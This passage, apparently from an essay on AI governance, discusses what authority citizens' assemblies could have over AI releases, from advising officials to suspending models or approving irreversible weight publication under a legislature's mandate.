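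According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed adding a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one. Its members could refuse a release, which none of the consultations on AI has allowed participants to do. But they would be using the company's right to withhold its own product, and that right doesn't include permission to expose outsiders to danger. A vote in favour of release therefore would not give the company that permission.

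| Design | Authority it could have |
|---|---|
| Open consultation | None of its own, though it can bring problems and ideas to officials |
| Forum run by a company | The company's permission to change its products |
| Assembly on a company's board | The power to stop the company's releases, but not to permit risks to outsiders |
| Assembly whose proposals go to a legislature | Public permission within one country, if the legislature agrees |
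| Assembly followed by a referendum | Permission given directly by a country's voters |
| Standing assembly with legal powers | Decisions within limits that a legislature has set |
| Global assembly without a treaty | Standards that governments may adopt, and perhaps a trusted report on whether they keep them |

Even a referendum would give permission only on behalf of the country that held it, and a global assembly would need governments to grant its powers.

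A standing assembly would need less authority to stop a model temporarily than to approve one. If it wrongly suspends a model for 60 days, patients and businesses may lose something important, but the developer can usually switch the model back on. If it wrongly approves publishing a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A legislature could therefore let the assembly order short suspensions by itself but require a parliamentary vote or a referendum for irreversible permissions.
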